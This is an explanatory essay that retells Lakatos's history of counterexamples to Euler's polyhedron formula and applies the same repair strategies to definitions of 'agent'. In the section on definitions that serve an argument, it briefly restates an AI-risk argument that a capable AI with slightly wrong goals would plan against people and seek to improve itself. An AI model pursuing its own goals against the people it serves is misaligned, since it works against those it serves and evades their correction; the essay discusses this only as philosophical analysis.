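# How definitions of agency are rescued from counterexamples: monster-barring, exception-barring and concept-stretching

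## Euler's polyhedron formula and the responses to its counterexamples

A definition of "agent" should cover people and animals, and perhaps some machines. If it also covers a bottle cap, its defenders can drop or repair the definition. The better repairs show what the definition had missed about agency, while others only exclude the bottle cap.

The classic study of how people repair a claim after a counterexample comes from the philosophy of mathematics. Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963) and its three further instalments trace how mathematicians responded, over some 150 years, to solids that did not obey a formula about polyhedra (solids with flat faces and straight edges). Most of the text is a dialogue between a teacher and pupils named after Greek letters, who argue over the formula. In the footnotes, Lakatos reports which mathematicians actually held these positions.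 He calls the dialogue a "distilled" history, so its order is tidier than the real one, and it often divides one mathematician's views among several pupils.

### The formula and Cauchy's proof

In 1750 the Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler was looking for a way to sort solids into kinds. Polygons are easy to sort, because one can count their sides, but two solids with the same number of faces can differ a good deal. Euler therefore counted the corners (vertices) and edges as well, and noticed a regularity:

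V − E + F = 2

Euler's formula is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces of a polyhedron. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A tetrahedron, the pyramid with four triangular faces, gives 4 − 6 + 4 = 2. Prisms and other pyramids also satisfy the formula. A solid that satisfies it is called Eulerian.

Euler at first admitted he had no strict proof, then offered one a year later. The dialogue centres on the proof Augustin-Louis Cauchy presented in 1811, a thought experiment in three steps. The numbers are easy to follow on a cube.

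1. **Remove a face and flatten the rest.** Imagine that the solid is hollow and has a skin of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the remaining skin flat on a blackboard. The edges may bend, but none of them disappears and neither does any vertex. Only F has changed, by one, so the formula holds for the solid exactly when V − E + F = 1 holds for the flat network. The cube's network gives 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
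2. **Triangulate.** Draw diagonals across every face that is not yet a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, and the total stays the same. The cube's five remaining squares need five diagonals, which gives 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. **Remove the triangles one by one.** Taking away a triangle removes either one edge and one face, or two edges, one vertex and one face. Neither changes the total. At the end a single triangle is left, with 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

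No step after the first changes the total, so the flat network must have the value 1 and the solid the value 2. Many nineteenth-century mathematicians thought this settled the matter. As late as 1890 the French mathematician Ernest de Jonquières wrote that Cauchy's proof should have ended all indecision.

The pupils in the dialogue question three of the lemmas, or smaller claims, on which the proof rests: that one can flatten any polyhedron after removing a face, that a diagonal always creates a new face, and that a triangle can come off in only two ways. The Teacher concedes all three doubts and claims only that the proof has broken one conjecture into several, which gives critics more places to attack.

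Gamma, one of the pupils, attacks the third lemma. Removing a triangle from the middle of the cube's network takes away one face but no edges or vertices, so the lemma is false, yet the cube still satisfies Euler's formula. Lakatos calls this a local counterexample because it refutes a step in the argument, whereas a global counterexample refutes the main claim. An example can be both, and much of what follows depends on whether it is.

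The Teacher patches the lemma by allowing only boundary triangles to be removed. Gamma refutes this version too, by removing boundary triangles in an order where the eighth takes away two edges and no vertex. This leaves two separate triangles and raises the total from 1 to 2. The lemma that survives is only that the triangles can be removed in some order that leaves the total unchanged until the last one. Cauchy had thought it trivial to find a suitable triangle at each stage. According to Lakatos, H. Reichardt was the first to propose a proof that a suitable order exists, in 1941.

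### The solids that break the formula

None of this touches the formula itself. The global counterexamples do, and they came from several directions.

The Swiss mathematician Simon Lhuilier published the nested cubes in 1812–13. This solid is a cube with a cubical cavity that does not reach the outer surface. He got the idea from a friend's mineral collection, where he had noticed opaque crystals inside translucent ones. Each of the two surfaces contributes 2 to V − E + F, so the total is 4. The solid is also a counterexample to the flattening lemma, because removing a face from one cube leaves the other closed. Lhuilier missed the twin tetrahedra, two tetrahedra that share only an edge or only a vertex. The German scholar F. C. Hessel described them in 1832. In both versions, V − E + F is 3.

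Johannes Kepler described and named the "urchin" in 1619, before Euler stated his formula. Geometers now call it the small stellated dodecahedron. Its faces are twelve five-pointed stars that pass through one another. Counting each whole star as one face with five long edges gives 12 vertices, 30 edges and 12 faces, so V − E + F = −6. Louis Poinsot, who rediscovered the solid in 1809, pointed out that Euler's formula does not apply to it.

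Lhuilier also found the picture frame and the crested cube. The frame has four bars with slanted joints at the corners, so every face is an ordinary four-sided polygon, and its total is 0. The crested cube is a large cube with a smaller one in the middle of its top face, leaving a square ring of that face visible. The cylinder, which Gamma brings up partly to provoke, has three faces (a top, a bottom and a jacket), two circular edges and no vertices.

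| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Nested cubes | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Twin tetrahedra sharing an edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Twin tetrahedra sharing a vertex | 7 | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| Urchin | 12 | 30 | 12 | −6 |
| Picture frame | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Cylinder | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Crested cube | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |

### Surrender

Gamma argues that one counterexample refutes a conjecture as well as ten would, so the class should respond to the nested cubes by scrapping the formula and trying something radically new. Lakatos calls this the method of surrender. Its logic is hard to fault, because "all polyhedra are Eulerian" is false if the nested cubes are a polyhedron. But it doesn't explain why the formula works for cubes, prisms and pyramids, and it discards the proof along with the claim. The Teacher gives up the claim but keeps the proof, reasoning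 that an argument can establish something of interest even when it fails to prove what it was meant to prove.

No mathematician in Lakatos's footnotes abandons the formula outright. Euler came closest when he ran into trouble with a proof and gave it up. Lhuilier later repaired the proof with what he called a trifling observation.

### Monster-barring

Delta takes the opposite view, arguing that the theorem has a proof, so the fault must lie with the alleged counterexample. Delta calls the pair of nested cubes a monster, not a polyhedron. Excluding it requires a definition of "polyhedron", and as the dialogue continues, each new solid prompts a new definition.

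Gamma starts from the natural definition of a polyhedron as a solid whose surface consists of polygonal faces (Definition 1), which Adrien-Marie Legendre had printed in a 1794 textbook. The nested cubes satisfy this definition. Delta answers that a polyhedron is a surface, a system of polygons (Definition 2), so the nested cubes are two polyhedra. Jonquières used the same argument against Lhuilier in 1890.

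The twin tetrahedra are the next counterexamples, and each pair forms one connected surface. Definition 3 excludes them with two conditions. Exactly two polygons must meet at every edge, which rules out the twins that share an edge. It must also be possible to pass from the inside of any polygon to the inside of any other without crossing an edge at a vertex, which rules out the twins that share only a point. August Möbius introduced this definition in 1865. Lakatos complains that later textbooks copied it without mentioning the solids that had made it necessary.

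Alpha, who has supplied most of the monsters, then suggests that Delta define a polyhedron as a system of polygons for which V − E + F = 2. This "Perfect Definition" would end the dispute, but the formula would then be true by definition and give no information about solids. Alpha means the suggestion as mockery, but Lakatos found mathematicians who had come close to it. In the 1860s Richard Baltzer proposed keeping the word "polyhedra" for the Eulerian ones and finding a special name for the rest, which he called "non-genuine". Ludwig Schläfli accepted star-polyhedra in general but rejected the urchin on the grounds that it does not satisfy the formula.

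The urchin passes Definition 3, so Delta turns from defining polyhedra to defining polygons. In a proper polygon, Delta says, exactly two edges meet at every vertex and the edges have no other points in common (Definition 4). The edges of a star cross, so a star is not a polygon. Gamma replies that the edges cross only because the star is drawn on a flat board. If one edge is lifted a little, the star becomes a closed loop whose edges meet only at the tips. Delta then asks for the area of a star-pentagon, but mathematicians had already worked out how to define that area.

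The picture frame satisfies every clause so far, so Delta adds Definition 5, which requires that through any point in space at least one plane cuts the polyhedron in a single polygon. Every plane through a point in the frame's opening cuts the frame in two separate polygons, so the frame is excluded. The definition is Jonquières's, and he may not have noticed that it also excludes other, unobjectionable solids. Lakatos remarks that it rules out some concave solids that have no tunnel and could be inflated into a sphere. Delta's last resort against the cylinder is to insist that an edge must have two vertices (Definition 6). George Pólya, whose work on mathematical discovery Lakatos admired, gave much the same answer to the same example in 1954.

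Alpha objects that the old concept seems to acquire a hidden clause for every counterexample. The theorem's wording stays the same while its meaning changes, so what began as a bold guess ends up as a convention. Monster-barring does have something in its favour. Eta, another pupil, took it up out of impatience with textbooks that stated the theorem for all polyhedra and then listed polyhedra for which it failed. A later speaker, Pi, argues that Euler's contemporaries had never counted frames or nested cubes as polyhedra, so the critics had stretched the concept. Even if Pi is right, Definition 5 is still a poor definition because it draws the line in the wrong place.

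### Exception-barring

Beta dislikes the words "monster" and "counterexample", the second of which sounds to him like a declaration of war. He says that the awkward solids are polyhedra and that the formula fails for them, so it is sensible to restrict the claim. Lakatos calls this exception-barring and distinguishes a piecemeal form from a wholesale one.

In the piecemeal form of exception-barring, one lists the exceptions. Beta is at first sure that the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. When the Teacher mentions the twin tetrahedra, Beta apologises and adds "multiple structure" to the list. The crested cube, which has none of these three features, is later a counterexample to the revised version too.

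Lhuilier had the same experience on a larger scale. His memoir listed cavities, tunnels and ring-shaped faces as the exceptions, and both he and his editor, Joseph Gergonne, believed that the list was complete. Twenty years later, Hessel's twin tetrahedra showed that it was not. Gergonne noted that the memoir has two distinct parts, a new proof of the theorem and a survey of the cases in which the theorem fails. The memoir does not explain why there should be exceptions to a proven theorem, or which step of the proof fails in each case. The method therefore relies only on counterexamples already found, and nobody can tell whether the list is complete.

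Some authors accepted that the theorem had exceptions and left it unchanged. In Lakatos's dialogue, Sigma holds that there are three sorts of mathematical statement: the true, the false, and those that are true in principle but admit exceptions. Lakatos took this doctrine from a paper of 1818–19 by J. B. Bérard. Delta and Alpha, who agree on little else, both protest that a statement about all polyhedra is false if it has exceptions. Beta agrees with them to the extent that he wants the theorem to state the restriction.

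Beta next excludes exceptions wholesale. Almost all the early evidence for the formula came from convex solids, those without dents or holes, so he proposes "all convex polyhedra are Eulerian" and makes no claim about the rest. Legendre had done something similar. He gave a general definition of polyhedra and a proof to go with it, then added in small print that he would consider only convex ones. Niels Henrik Abel reasoned in the same way about functions in 1826. He found that general theorems about them rested on experience with functions that can be written as power series, and he restricted the theorems to those.

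Restricting the formula to convex polyhedra is more orderly than listing exceptions, but the Teacher finds two faults in it. The restriction may still admit counterexamples, since the cylinder, if it counts as a polyhedron, is convex and has the value 1. It may also exclude too much. If one corner of an octahedron is pushed inwards to make a dent, the solid is no longer convex, but it has the same number of vertices, edges and faces, so the formula still holds. Poinsot observed in 1809 that Legendre's proof works unchanged for infinitely many solids with dents. Convexity was not drawn from the proof, and the convex solids are neither the same set as those the proof covers nor the same set as those that satisfy the formula.

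### Monster-adjustment

Rho accepts both that the urchin is a polyhedron and that the formula is true, but he rejects the way the others count. He says that anyone who looks at the urchin without prejudice sees triangles, not stars. Each of the twelve spikes has five triangular faces, which makes 60 faces. The 12 tips of the spikes and the 20 points where neighbouring spikes meet at their bases make 32 vertices. There are 90 edges, so 32 − 90 + 60 = 2, as the formula requires.

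This is monster-adjustment, which redescribes the counterexample until it fits the claim. Jonquières argued for the triangular urchin in 1890. Poinsot used star-polyhedra in 1809 to show that the formula can fail, but in 1858 he wrote that it holds for every polyhedron, star-polyhedra included. His only hint of an explanation is a remark at the start of the later paper that one can reduce the whole theory to polyhedra with triangular faces. Lakatos infers that Poinsot had come to see triangles where he used to see stars, and had not told his readers that he had changed his mind.

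In 1863 Ludwig Matthiessen applied the method to every apparent exception, arguing that each has hidden edges and faces and that the formula holds once one counts them. On the crested cube he drew two edges across the square ring, joining the small cube to the rim of the large one. This divides the ring into two faces, and the count becomes 16 − 26 + 12 = 2. Jonquières cut the same ring completely into triangles, which gives 16 − 32 + 18 = 2. The two men thus disagreed about how many hidden edges the solid had, though both counts satisfied the formula.

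That disagreement is a good reason to distrust the method. Alpha accepts both descriptions of the urchin, as a body of 60 triangles and as a body of 12 stars, since both are accurate. But the formula fails when the faces are counted as stars, and Rho's only ground for dismissing that description is that failure. The extra edges can still be useful. Hessel drew such edges in 1832 to explain an exception, by showing how the solid differs from a similar one that obeys the formula. Thirty years later, Matthiessen used them to deny that there was an exception.

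Jonquières barred the nested cubes and the picture frame as monsters but adjusted the urchin and the crested cube. Lakatos's labels apply to moves in an argument, and one person can make several such moves in a single paper.

### Lemma-incorporation

The Teacher's own method begins with the proof. The picture frame is a genuine polyhedron for which the formula is false, so the Teacher looks for the step of Cauchy's argument that fails. With one face removed, the rest of the frame cannot be stretched flat, which violates the flattening lemma. The Teacher therefore makes that lemma a condition of the theorem, calling a polyhedron "simple" if it can be stretched onto a plane after one face is removed. The improved claim is that all simple polyhedra are Eulerian. It excludes nested cubes, twin tetrahedra and the urchin for the same reason as the frame, so it doesn't need a list of exceptions.

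Alpha tests the new theorem with the crested cube, which is simple because it can be inflated into a ball, but for which V − E + F is 3. The Teacher therefore looks for another guilty lemma in the proof. Beta has suspected the second step for some time, in which every diagonal is supposed to add one edge and one face. This fails on a ring-shaped face, because a line from the inner square to the outer one leaves the ring in one piece, and only a second line divides it. Beta expects the Teacher to require that all faces be triangles, which would work but would also exclude the ordinary cube. The Teacher instead requires only what the ring-shaped face violates, that any diagonal cuts its face in two. The Teacher calls such faces simply connected, and the theorem becomes "for a simple polyhedron with simply connected faces, V − E + F = 2".

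Lemma-incorporation, the method of Lakatos's Teacher, restricts the claim just as exception-barring does, and Beta is right that a careful enough exception-barrer would reach the same restriction. But "convex" was a guess at a safe region, whereas "simple" and "simply connected" are conditions the proof uses, so they explain why the excluded solids were excluded. Finding these conditions requires identifying exactly which step fails, and Beta's suggestion about triangles shows how easy it is to get this wrong.

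The method appeared late. Lakatos credits Philipp Ludwig Seidel with first stating the rule, in an 1847 paper on infinite series of functions. J. C. Becker took the corresponding step for polyhedra in 1869, when he pointed out that Cauchy had assumed, without saying so, that every polyhedron is simple. By then the counterexamples had been in print for more than half a century, but mathematicians had barred or listed them, and hardly anyone had re-examined the proof.

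The cylinder is a problem for this method too. It is simple, because the rest of it can be flattened once its bottom is removed. Its faces are simply connected if every diagonal cuts the face in two. A diagonal joins two vertices, and the cylinder has none, so no diagonal can violate this condition. The cylinder therefore meets both conditions but has the value 1, which makes it a global counterexample that refutes no lemma on the list.

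Alpha first calls the cylinder a joke. This is monster-barring, which he had ridiculed Delta for. He then says that everybody had understood the lemmas to include more than they stated, for instance that a face must have at least one diagonal if one is going to triangulate it. Gamma accepts the extra lemma but wants it announced as new. In Gamma's view, the cylinder revealed a gap in the list of lemmas, and claiming that the missing clause had been there all along rewrites history. Lemma-incorporation therefore gives no more certainty than its rivals, but it does give mathematicians a place to look when the next counterexample comes.

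Turning a proof's lemmas into conditions also limits the theorem to the solids that proof can handle. Gergonne's proof supposes that one face of the solid is transparent and that an eye close to it can see the inside of all the others. If its main lemma becomes a condition, the theorem covers only solids with at least one face from which the whole interior is visible. That excludes badly dented solids, which Cauchy's rubber-sheet proof handles easily. Cauchy's proof also leaves out some solids that satisfy the formula. The great stellated dodecahedron, another body made of twelve stars, is not simple in the sense his proof requires, yet it has 20 vertices, 30 edges and 12 faces, and 20 − 30 + 12 = 2.

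A plainer case is a cube with a square tunnel bored through it. It has 16 vertices (the 8 corners of the cube and 4 at each mouth of the tunnel), 24 edges (12 outer edges, 4 around each mouth and 4 along the tunnel) and 10 faces (4 outer walls, 4 tunnel walls and 2 square rings). This solid violates both of the Teacher's conditions but still satisfies the formula, since 16 − 24 + 10 = 2.

### A formula that covers the exceptions

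Zeta suggests the class has been asking too narrow a question. The original problem was to find how V, E and F are related in any polyhedron, and the value 2 attracted attention only because the first solids people examined happened to have it. Zeta therefore works out the values for the other solids by building them from simple pieces, rather than just marking off the solids that give 2.

A single polygon has as many vertices as edges and one face, so its total, V − E + F, is 1. Suppose a second polygon is joined to it along a chain of edges. A chain has one more vertex than it has edges, so the second polygon adds one fewer vertex than edges. It also adds one face, so the total stays at 1, as it does for every further polygon added this way. The final polygon fills the last opening in the surface, adding a face but no vertices or edges, which brings the total to 2. This construction therefore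 gives Euler's formula again.

Now glue two finished solids together at one face each. Their totals add up to 4. The two glued faces disappear, and around the joint equal numbers of vertices and edges merge and cancel out. The result is 4 − 2 = 2. If one glues the two solids together at two places, as with two U-shaped blocks that meet at both ends, four faces disappear and the total is 0. That is the picture frame. Gluing on a third solid at two places gives −2. In general, for n solids joined in this way,

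V − E + F = 2 − 2(n − 1).

A solid without a tunnel has n = 1, and every tunnel raises n by one. The urchin's −6 is the value for n = 5. Lakatos has Rho reach the same result with a different argument, which Reinhold Hoppe gave in 1879. If the frame were made of soft clay, cutting through one of its bars would add two faces and equal numbers of vertices and edges. This would leave an ordinary solid without a tunnel, whose value is 2, so the frame's value must be 0.

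Ring-shaped faces need one more term. Draw a single edge across the ring on the crested cube, from the inner square to the outer one. The ring is now an ordinary face with a slit in it, and the count is 16 − 25 + 11 = 2. Rub the edge out again and the number of faces does not change, so the total goes up by one. Let e be the number of edges that one can delete from a face in this way without losing the face. A plain ring has e = 1 and an ordinary polygon has e = 0. For a single closed surface the formula is then

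V − E + F = 2 − 2(n − 1) + the sum of e over all faces.

If the solid has cavities, one works out this value for each separate surface and adds the results.

The crested cube has no tunnel and one ring, so the formula gives 2 − 0 + 1 = 3, which agrees with the direct count of 16 − 24 + 11. For the cube with the square tunnel, n = 2 and there are two rings, which gives 2 − 2 + 2 = 2. This cube satisfied Euler's formula only by coincidence, because the 2 subtracted for the tunnel cancels the 2 added for the rings. The nested cubes have two surfaces, each contributing 2, for a total of 4. The wider formula covers solids that were monsters or exceptions under the old one, and lets us calculate their values in advance.

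Lhuilier had come close to this in 1812–13. In modern form, his formula was V − E + F = 2(C − T + 1) + P, where C is the number of cavities, T the number of tunnels and P the number of polygons lying inside other faces. It gives the right value for every solid in his list of exceptions. But he reached it by generalising from those exceptions rather than deriving it from a construction, and it fails for cases just beyond them. A cavity in the shape of a picture frame adds 0 to V − E + F, but Lhuilier's formula adds 2. It is not obvious how many tunnels a branching tunnel counts as. If two inner polygons on a face share an edge, Lhuilier counts two, although they form only one ring.

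Zeta's formula also has gaps, since it covers neither the twin tetrahedra nor the cylinder. Sigma is about to extend it to the twin tetrahedra when Gamma objects to so many trivial refinements, and the class moves on. The formula does not cover the cylinder because its construction starts from a single vertex, and the cylinder has none.

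## How the responses carry over from theorems to definitions of agency

In the last part of Lakatos's dialogue, Pi argues that the monster-barrers kept the concept of a polyhedron as it was and that their critics stretched it. Until then, Delta seems to be the one who keeps changing position, offering a new definition of "polyhedron" for every new solid, and the critics accuse Delta of shrinking the concept to protect the formula.

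### Who moved the boundary?

Pi argues from what "polyhedron" meant when Euler stated the formula. Geometers had in mind the regular solids, prisms, pyramids, other convex solids and a few with shallow dents. The formula holds for all of these, and Cauchy's proof works for them without a gap. The picture frame and the nested cubes therefore refuted only a broader conjecture, which nobody had made. Delta was unlucky that Legendre's textbook definition covered far more solids than Legendre realised. If it had covered only the narrower class, the critics, rather than Delta, would have had to write the long definitions. Pi gives an example of such a definition, in which a "complex polyhedron" is a cluster of ordinary polyhedra that meet at matching faces.

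Counting revisions doesn't show who changed the concept, since someone may revise a definition many times to keep the concept the same. One has to know what the word covered beforehand, but its first users may have disagreed about the disputed case or never considered it. Lakatos admits in a footnote that Pi's account is historically false, because Kepler had counted star-polyhedra among the regular solids long before Euler.

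Gamma accepts Pi's correction and concludes that if all six of Delta's definitions describe the old concept, monster-barring has only restated what geometers already had. Beta adds that anyone who kept to the narrow concept would have found every step of Cauchy's proof obvious, and would never have thought of making "can be stretched flat" a condition. Stretching the concept may have been unfair to the original claim, but it revealed the hidden conditions.

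Lakatos distinguishes naive from theoretical concept-stretching. Naive stretching applies a word to a new thing because the wording allows it or the thing looks similar. Theoretical stretching applies it because an existing argument turns out to work for the new thing. Pi's example is a globe with a political map on it. Nobody had called that a polyhedron, but one can cut out a country, stretch the rest flat and carry out all of Cauchy's proof, provided no country or sea is ring-shaped. Pi therefore wants the theorem to be about "objects" instead of polyhedra. This is a proof-generated concept, because the proof determines what it covers. It includes the globe, which the old concept did not, and excludes the picture frame, which Pi says the old concept never covered either.

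Theoretical stretching eventually reaches a limit, as Zeta's construction did at the cylinder, but naive stretching can go on forever because one can always loosen a word further. Pi calls the counterexamples that only naive stretching can reach "freaks" and distrusts them because they may belong to some other theory. Theta answers that freaks can force people to invent that theory. Arthur Cayley and Johann Listing each invented one in 1861, after allowing edges without vertices.

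Not every gain in coverage is worth having. Becker spent years on a general formula that he believed would close the subject, then learned that Lhuilier had known it more than fifty years earlier. He added a term from Camille Jordan, but found that Listing's version was still more general. Gamma would rather have one surprising counterexample than more such formulas.

### From theorems to adequacy claims

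Definitions of agency seldom come with a theorem. Their defenders usually make an adequacy claim, that the definition picks out the things people already meant by "agent". This implies that everything satisfying the definition is an agent, so a bottle cap that satisfies it is a false positive. It also implies that every agent satisfies the definition, so an agent it leaves out is a false negative.

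Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, give both kinds of counterexample to definitions that rely on behaviour alone. The best poker player at the table can lose through bad luck, and a brain keeps its capacity for agency when the body cannot carry out its intentions. A definition based on results would exclude both. Some definitions also count a sufficiently complex thermostat as an agent, and Kagan and colleagues object mainly on the intuition that most people would not want to call it one.

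Their remedy is to sort systems by how they process information. Let I(t) be a system's input at time t, R(t) its output and ε(t) random noise.

- **Class I:** R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t). The system only rescales its input, so one could work back from the output to the input, apart from the noise.
- **Class II:** R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t). A fixed rule T filters or reshapes the input, and the system may have a memory.
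- **Class III:** The rule itself changes as a result of the system's earlier activity.

Kagan and colleagues propose that being a Class III system is necessary for agency but not sufficient, so only a false negative, an agent outside Class III, could refute their condition. A chess program that looks ahead under fixed rules is a candidate, because it compares moves and picks the best, but its rules never change.

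Kagan and colleagues put the on/off thermostat in Class I, but it does not match the equation for that class, because knowing whether the heating is on is not enough to work out the temperature. They also put "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, though engineers use that name for on/off control. Both classes are below Class III, so the expected verdict holds either way. This suggests that they relied more on that verdict than on the equations when they classified the thermostat.

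Geometers had firmer evidence, because they agreed that V − E + F = 4 for the nested cubes and disputed only whether the nested cubes were a polyhedron. No similar calculation can show that a thermostat is not an agent, so someone defending a definition that counts it as one can reject the intuition that it isn't. The responses to a counterexample carry over as follows.

| Response | What a defender can do when a thermostat satisfies the definition |
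|---|---|
| Surrender | Drop the definition |
| Monster-barring | Tighten a word such as "goal" or "action" until the thermostat no longer satisfies it |
| Exception-barring | Admit the failure and claim adequacy only for, say, animals |
| Monster-adjustment | Redescribe the thermostat as having no goal of its own, only its owner's |
| Lemma-incorporation | Find the step in an argument about agents that fails for thermostats, and make that step a condition |
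| Concept-stretching | Accept that the thermostat is an agent |

### Definitions that serve an argument

Lemma-incorporation works only when the definition is used in an argument, because the counterexample has to refute one of the argument's steps. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, an essay on AI risk, clarifies "goal-directed" for use in one such argument. According to the Misspecified Goal argument, very intelligent AI systems will make long-term plans to achieve their goals, so a system whose goals are even slightly wrong will work against us. If the definition of "goal-directed" also covers thermostats, the argument fails, because a thermostat with a slightly wrong setting overheats the room but doesn't work against anybody. The step that fails is the one about long-term plans, so the ability to plan becomes a condition in the definition, which excludes the thermostat regardless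 of anyone's intuitions about it.

*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) provides a fuller example. Its definition requires an agent to build a model of the world, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of alternative actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability). Adlam and colleagues know that others use "agent" more widely. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook treats a thermostat as a simple reflex agent, and the biologist Michael Levin has argued that memories can be agents, since a traumatic memory can maintain itself against attempts to suppress it. Adlam and colleagues set such cases aside without claiming that theirs is the only correct concept.

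Their argument uses each condition, so this is not monster-barring, although it may look like it. Under the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Building a world-model requires copying information from the environment, and comparing actions requires copying the model once for each action. A purely quantum system cannot do either in general. Even with unlimited perfect copies, it would fail the third condition, because quantum dynamics are linear and no linear operation can compare the simulated outcomes and reliably carry out the best action. The argument does not apply to a thermostat, which does not deliberate over copies of a model. The title is therefore broader than the result, which leaves open whether a purely quantum system could be a reflex agent.

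Adlam and colleagues also consider a possible counterexample to one step in their argument. A system might act well by looking up each action in a stored table, without modelling anything at the time. They reply that in a complex environment the table would need an entry for every combination of circumstances and goals, which is not feasible. This reply does not cover simple environments, where a short table would be enough. Lakatos's Teacher would therefore include "in a complex environment" in the statement of the result.

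### Lists of test cases

When people have no argument to examine, they test definitions on examples. *Comparison of terms related to agency*, a wiki page, lists questions to ask about a system, such as whether it searches through possible answers, has an explicit model of the world or hits a small target in a large space of possibilities. It then lists 21 examples to check against, including humans, natural selection, a bottle cap, a plant, a thermostat and an agent that always twitches, but gives no verdicts on them. Such a list can show where two definitions disagree, but not which of them is right.

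The comments on *We are confused about agency*, an essay about research culture in AI safety, contain a list that runs from a thermostat through a nematode worm, a dog and Amazon to the United Kingdom and all of humanity over the last thousand years. One participant, judging the items "for fun", counted a robot arm and a steered rocket as agents, natural selection as not an agent, and a thermostat as a very weak agent or none at all. They found thinking in terms of agents sometimes useful for the United Kingdom and almost never useful for humanity. They regarded agents as a cluster of things that share properties, such as learning and planning, and expected no sharp definition. This is a mild form of surrender, since it gives up the definition but keeps the word. It also leaves unclear how many of the properties something needs to count as an agent, since a steered rocket need not learn anything.

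Whether a nation counts as an agent depends on what the concept is for. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) treats corporations as a conventional case of collective legal agency and puts states in the same group. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which bases its theory of agency on how organisms maintain themselves, counts a society, city or nation as an agent only if there is evidence that it sustains its own organisation at that scale, and not merely because it is a complex collective. A state can sign contracts without meeting that condition, so it can count as an agent under the first account but not the second. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) likewise notes that definitions of "agent" vary with their purposes, and does not look for a canonical one.

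Another test, from online discussions of agency, is that a definition should not count a black hole as an agent. It came up in an exchange over active inference, a theory of how organisms persist. A supporter of the theory had defined an agent as something that maintains a boundary between its inside and its outside. A rock seems to do that too, but the supporter explained this away by saying that a rock has no inside in the relevant sense. Pressing on its surface moves the whole rock, so it is all boundary. By the same reasoning, a gas is all inside and no boundary, so it is not an agent either. The supporter was less sure about black holes, and stretched the concept by speculating that they might be agents whose actions are all internal.

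The critic who proposed the test had noticed that black holes also tend to satisfy other definitions of agency. The definitions or the intuition might be wrong, or black holes might really be an odd kind of agent, and we can't tell which from the example alone. Another reader of *We are confused about agency* asked whether anyone could rule out on theoretical grounds that physics itself is an agent, one that optimises for paths of least action (a quantity that physicists use to work out how things move). If physics counts as an agent, the word no longer distinguishes some things from others.

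### Starting from intuitions or from purposes

AI safety researchers have argued over whether a definition of goal-directedness should start from intuitions or from its intended use. In the forward approach, researchers collect intuitions about which systems have goals, formalise them, and only then check whether the resulting definition supports the arguments about AI risk. In the backward approach, they start with those arguments and work out what property the arguments require.

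The main objection to the backward approach came from a researcher who had tried it on arguments that an AI system with almost any goal would want to improve itself and reason better. The arguments all seemed to rely on the property that a goal-directed system tries to get better at achieving its goals. But this was the idea that needed defining, so the arguments didn't help define it.

One reply was that the forward approach might lead people to reject a definition that works well in the arguments merely because it conflicts with an intuition. On this view, intuitions can guide the search, but conflict with one should not be enough to rule out a definition. Another reply was that if the forward approach relies only on intuitions about humans, it will miss a good deal, and if it also relies on intuitions about superintelligent machines, it is not so different from its rival. The objector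 largely agreed with both replies, but still expected to find a core concept first and adapt it to particular uses afterwards.

The objection shows that those arguments were too coarse, which is a reason to spell them out. Cauchy's proof is also about polyhedra in general, and it yielded conditions only because it flattened and triangulated them. An argument about self-improvement could be just as specific. The system would have to foresee how a change to itself would affect its later success and be able to make that change, neither of which a thermostat can do.

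### Widening and narrowing "agent"

In AI research, the meaning of "agent" has broadened through use, and several recent authors have tried to narrow it again. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces the word to a 1973 paper that described a computational actor as "an active agent which plays a role on cue according to a script". By 1995, Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings were warning that "agent" might become a "noise term". Two recent papers from the same conference use it for a hierarchy of language models that makes medical decisions and for systems that learn to play hide and seek.

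Bent proposes that an agent must, at minimum, have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through planning in several steps, and keep a representation of its environment from one interaction to the next. Simple chatbots, basic classifiers and static expert systems (programs that apply a fixed body of expert knowledge) do not qualify. Bent is drawing a new boundary rather than restoring an old one, because a performer that follows a script on cue would fail the planning test. Pi's defence of the monster-barrers therefore does not apply here.

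The new boundary is also inconsistent. Bent excludes static expert systems partly because they do not learn, but learning is not one of the three requirements. A standard robot vacuum cleaner still counts as an agent, even though Bent says it cannot improve through experience. Expert systems may well fail for another reason, such as having no effect on their surroundings, but then their inability to learn is irrelevant.

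Ferreira's *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) is mainly about AI assistants but sets a different minimum for agents of every kind. A system, however capable, is an agent only if it has all of perception, intent, constraint, feedback and "affective-conative inference", which means weighing what matters in the situation given the system's commitments and the people it serves. The robot vacuum cleaner would probably lack the last of these.

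The two definitions do not conflict if they are stipulations, since each author may use a word as they please. They conflict only if both are adequacy claims. Bent comes close to making one by deriving the requirements from recurring themes in the literature. Bent also wants the definition to make research easier to compare and reproduce, and one could check whether it does.

### Three questions for a repair

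The history of the polyhedra suggests three questions to put to any repaired definition of agency:

1. Does the repair come from seeing why the argument failed?
2. Does it settle cases that nobody used to build it?
3. Can the repaired claim still fail?

Adding the ability to plan as a condition in the Misspecified Goal argument does well on the first question, because we can see from the thermostat counterexample which step depended on planning. Adding "and is not a thermostat" would also exclude the thermostat, but it wouldn't explain why. If a definition isn't used in an argument, there is no failed step to find, so the repair has to be judged by the other two questions.

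The Teacher drew the condition "simple" from the picture frame, but it also determined which other solids qualified, and the globe did. Anyone can check the globe by counting countries, borders and the points where borders meet. New cases are harder to use in work on agency because the verdict on them may be another intuition. They count for more when something other than the definition can settle them, such as whether a system actually makes long-term plans.

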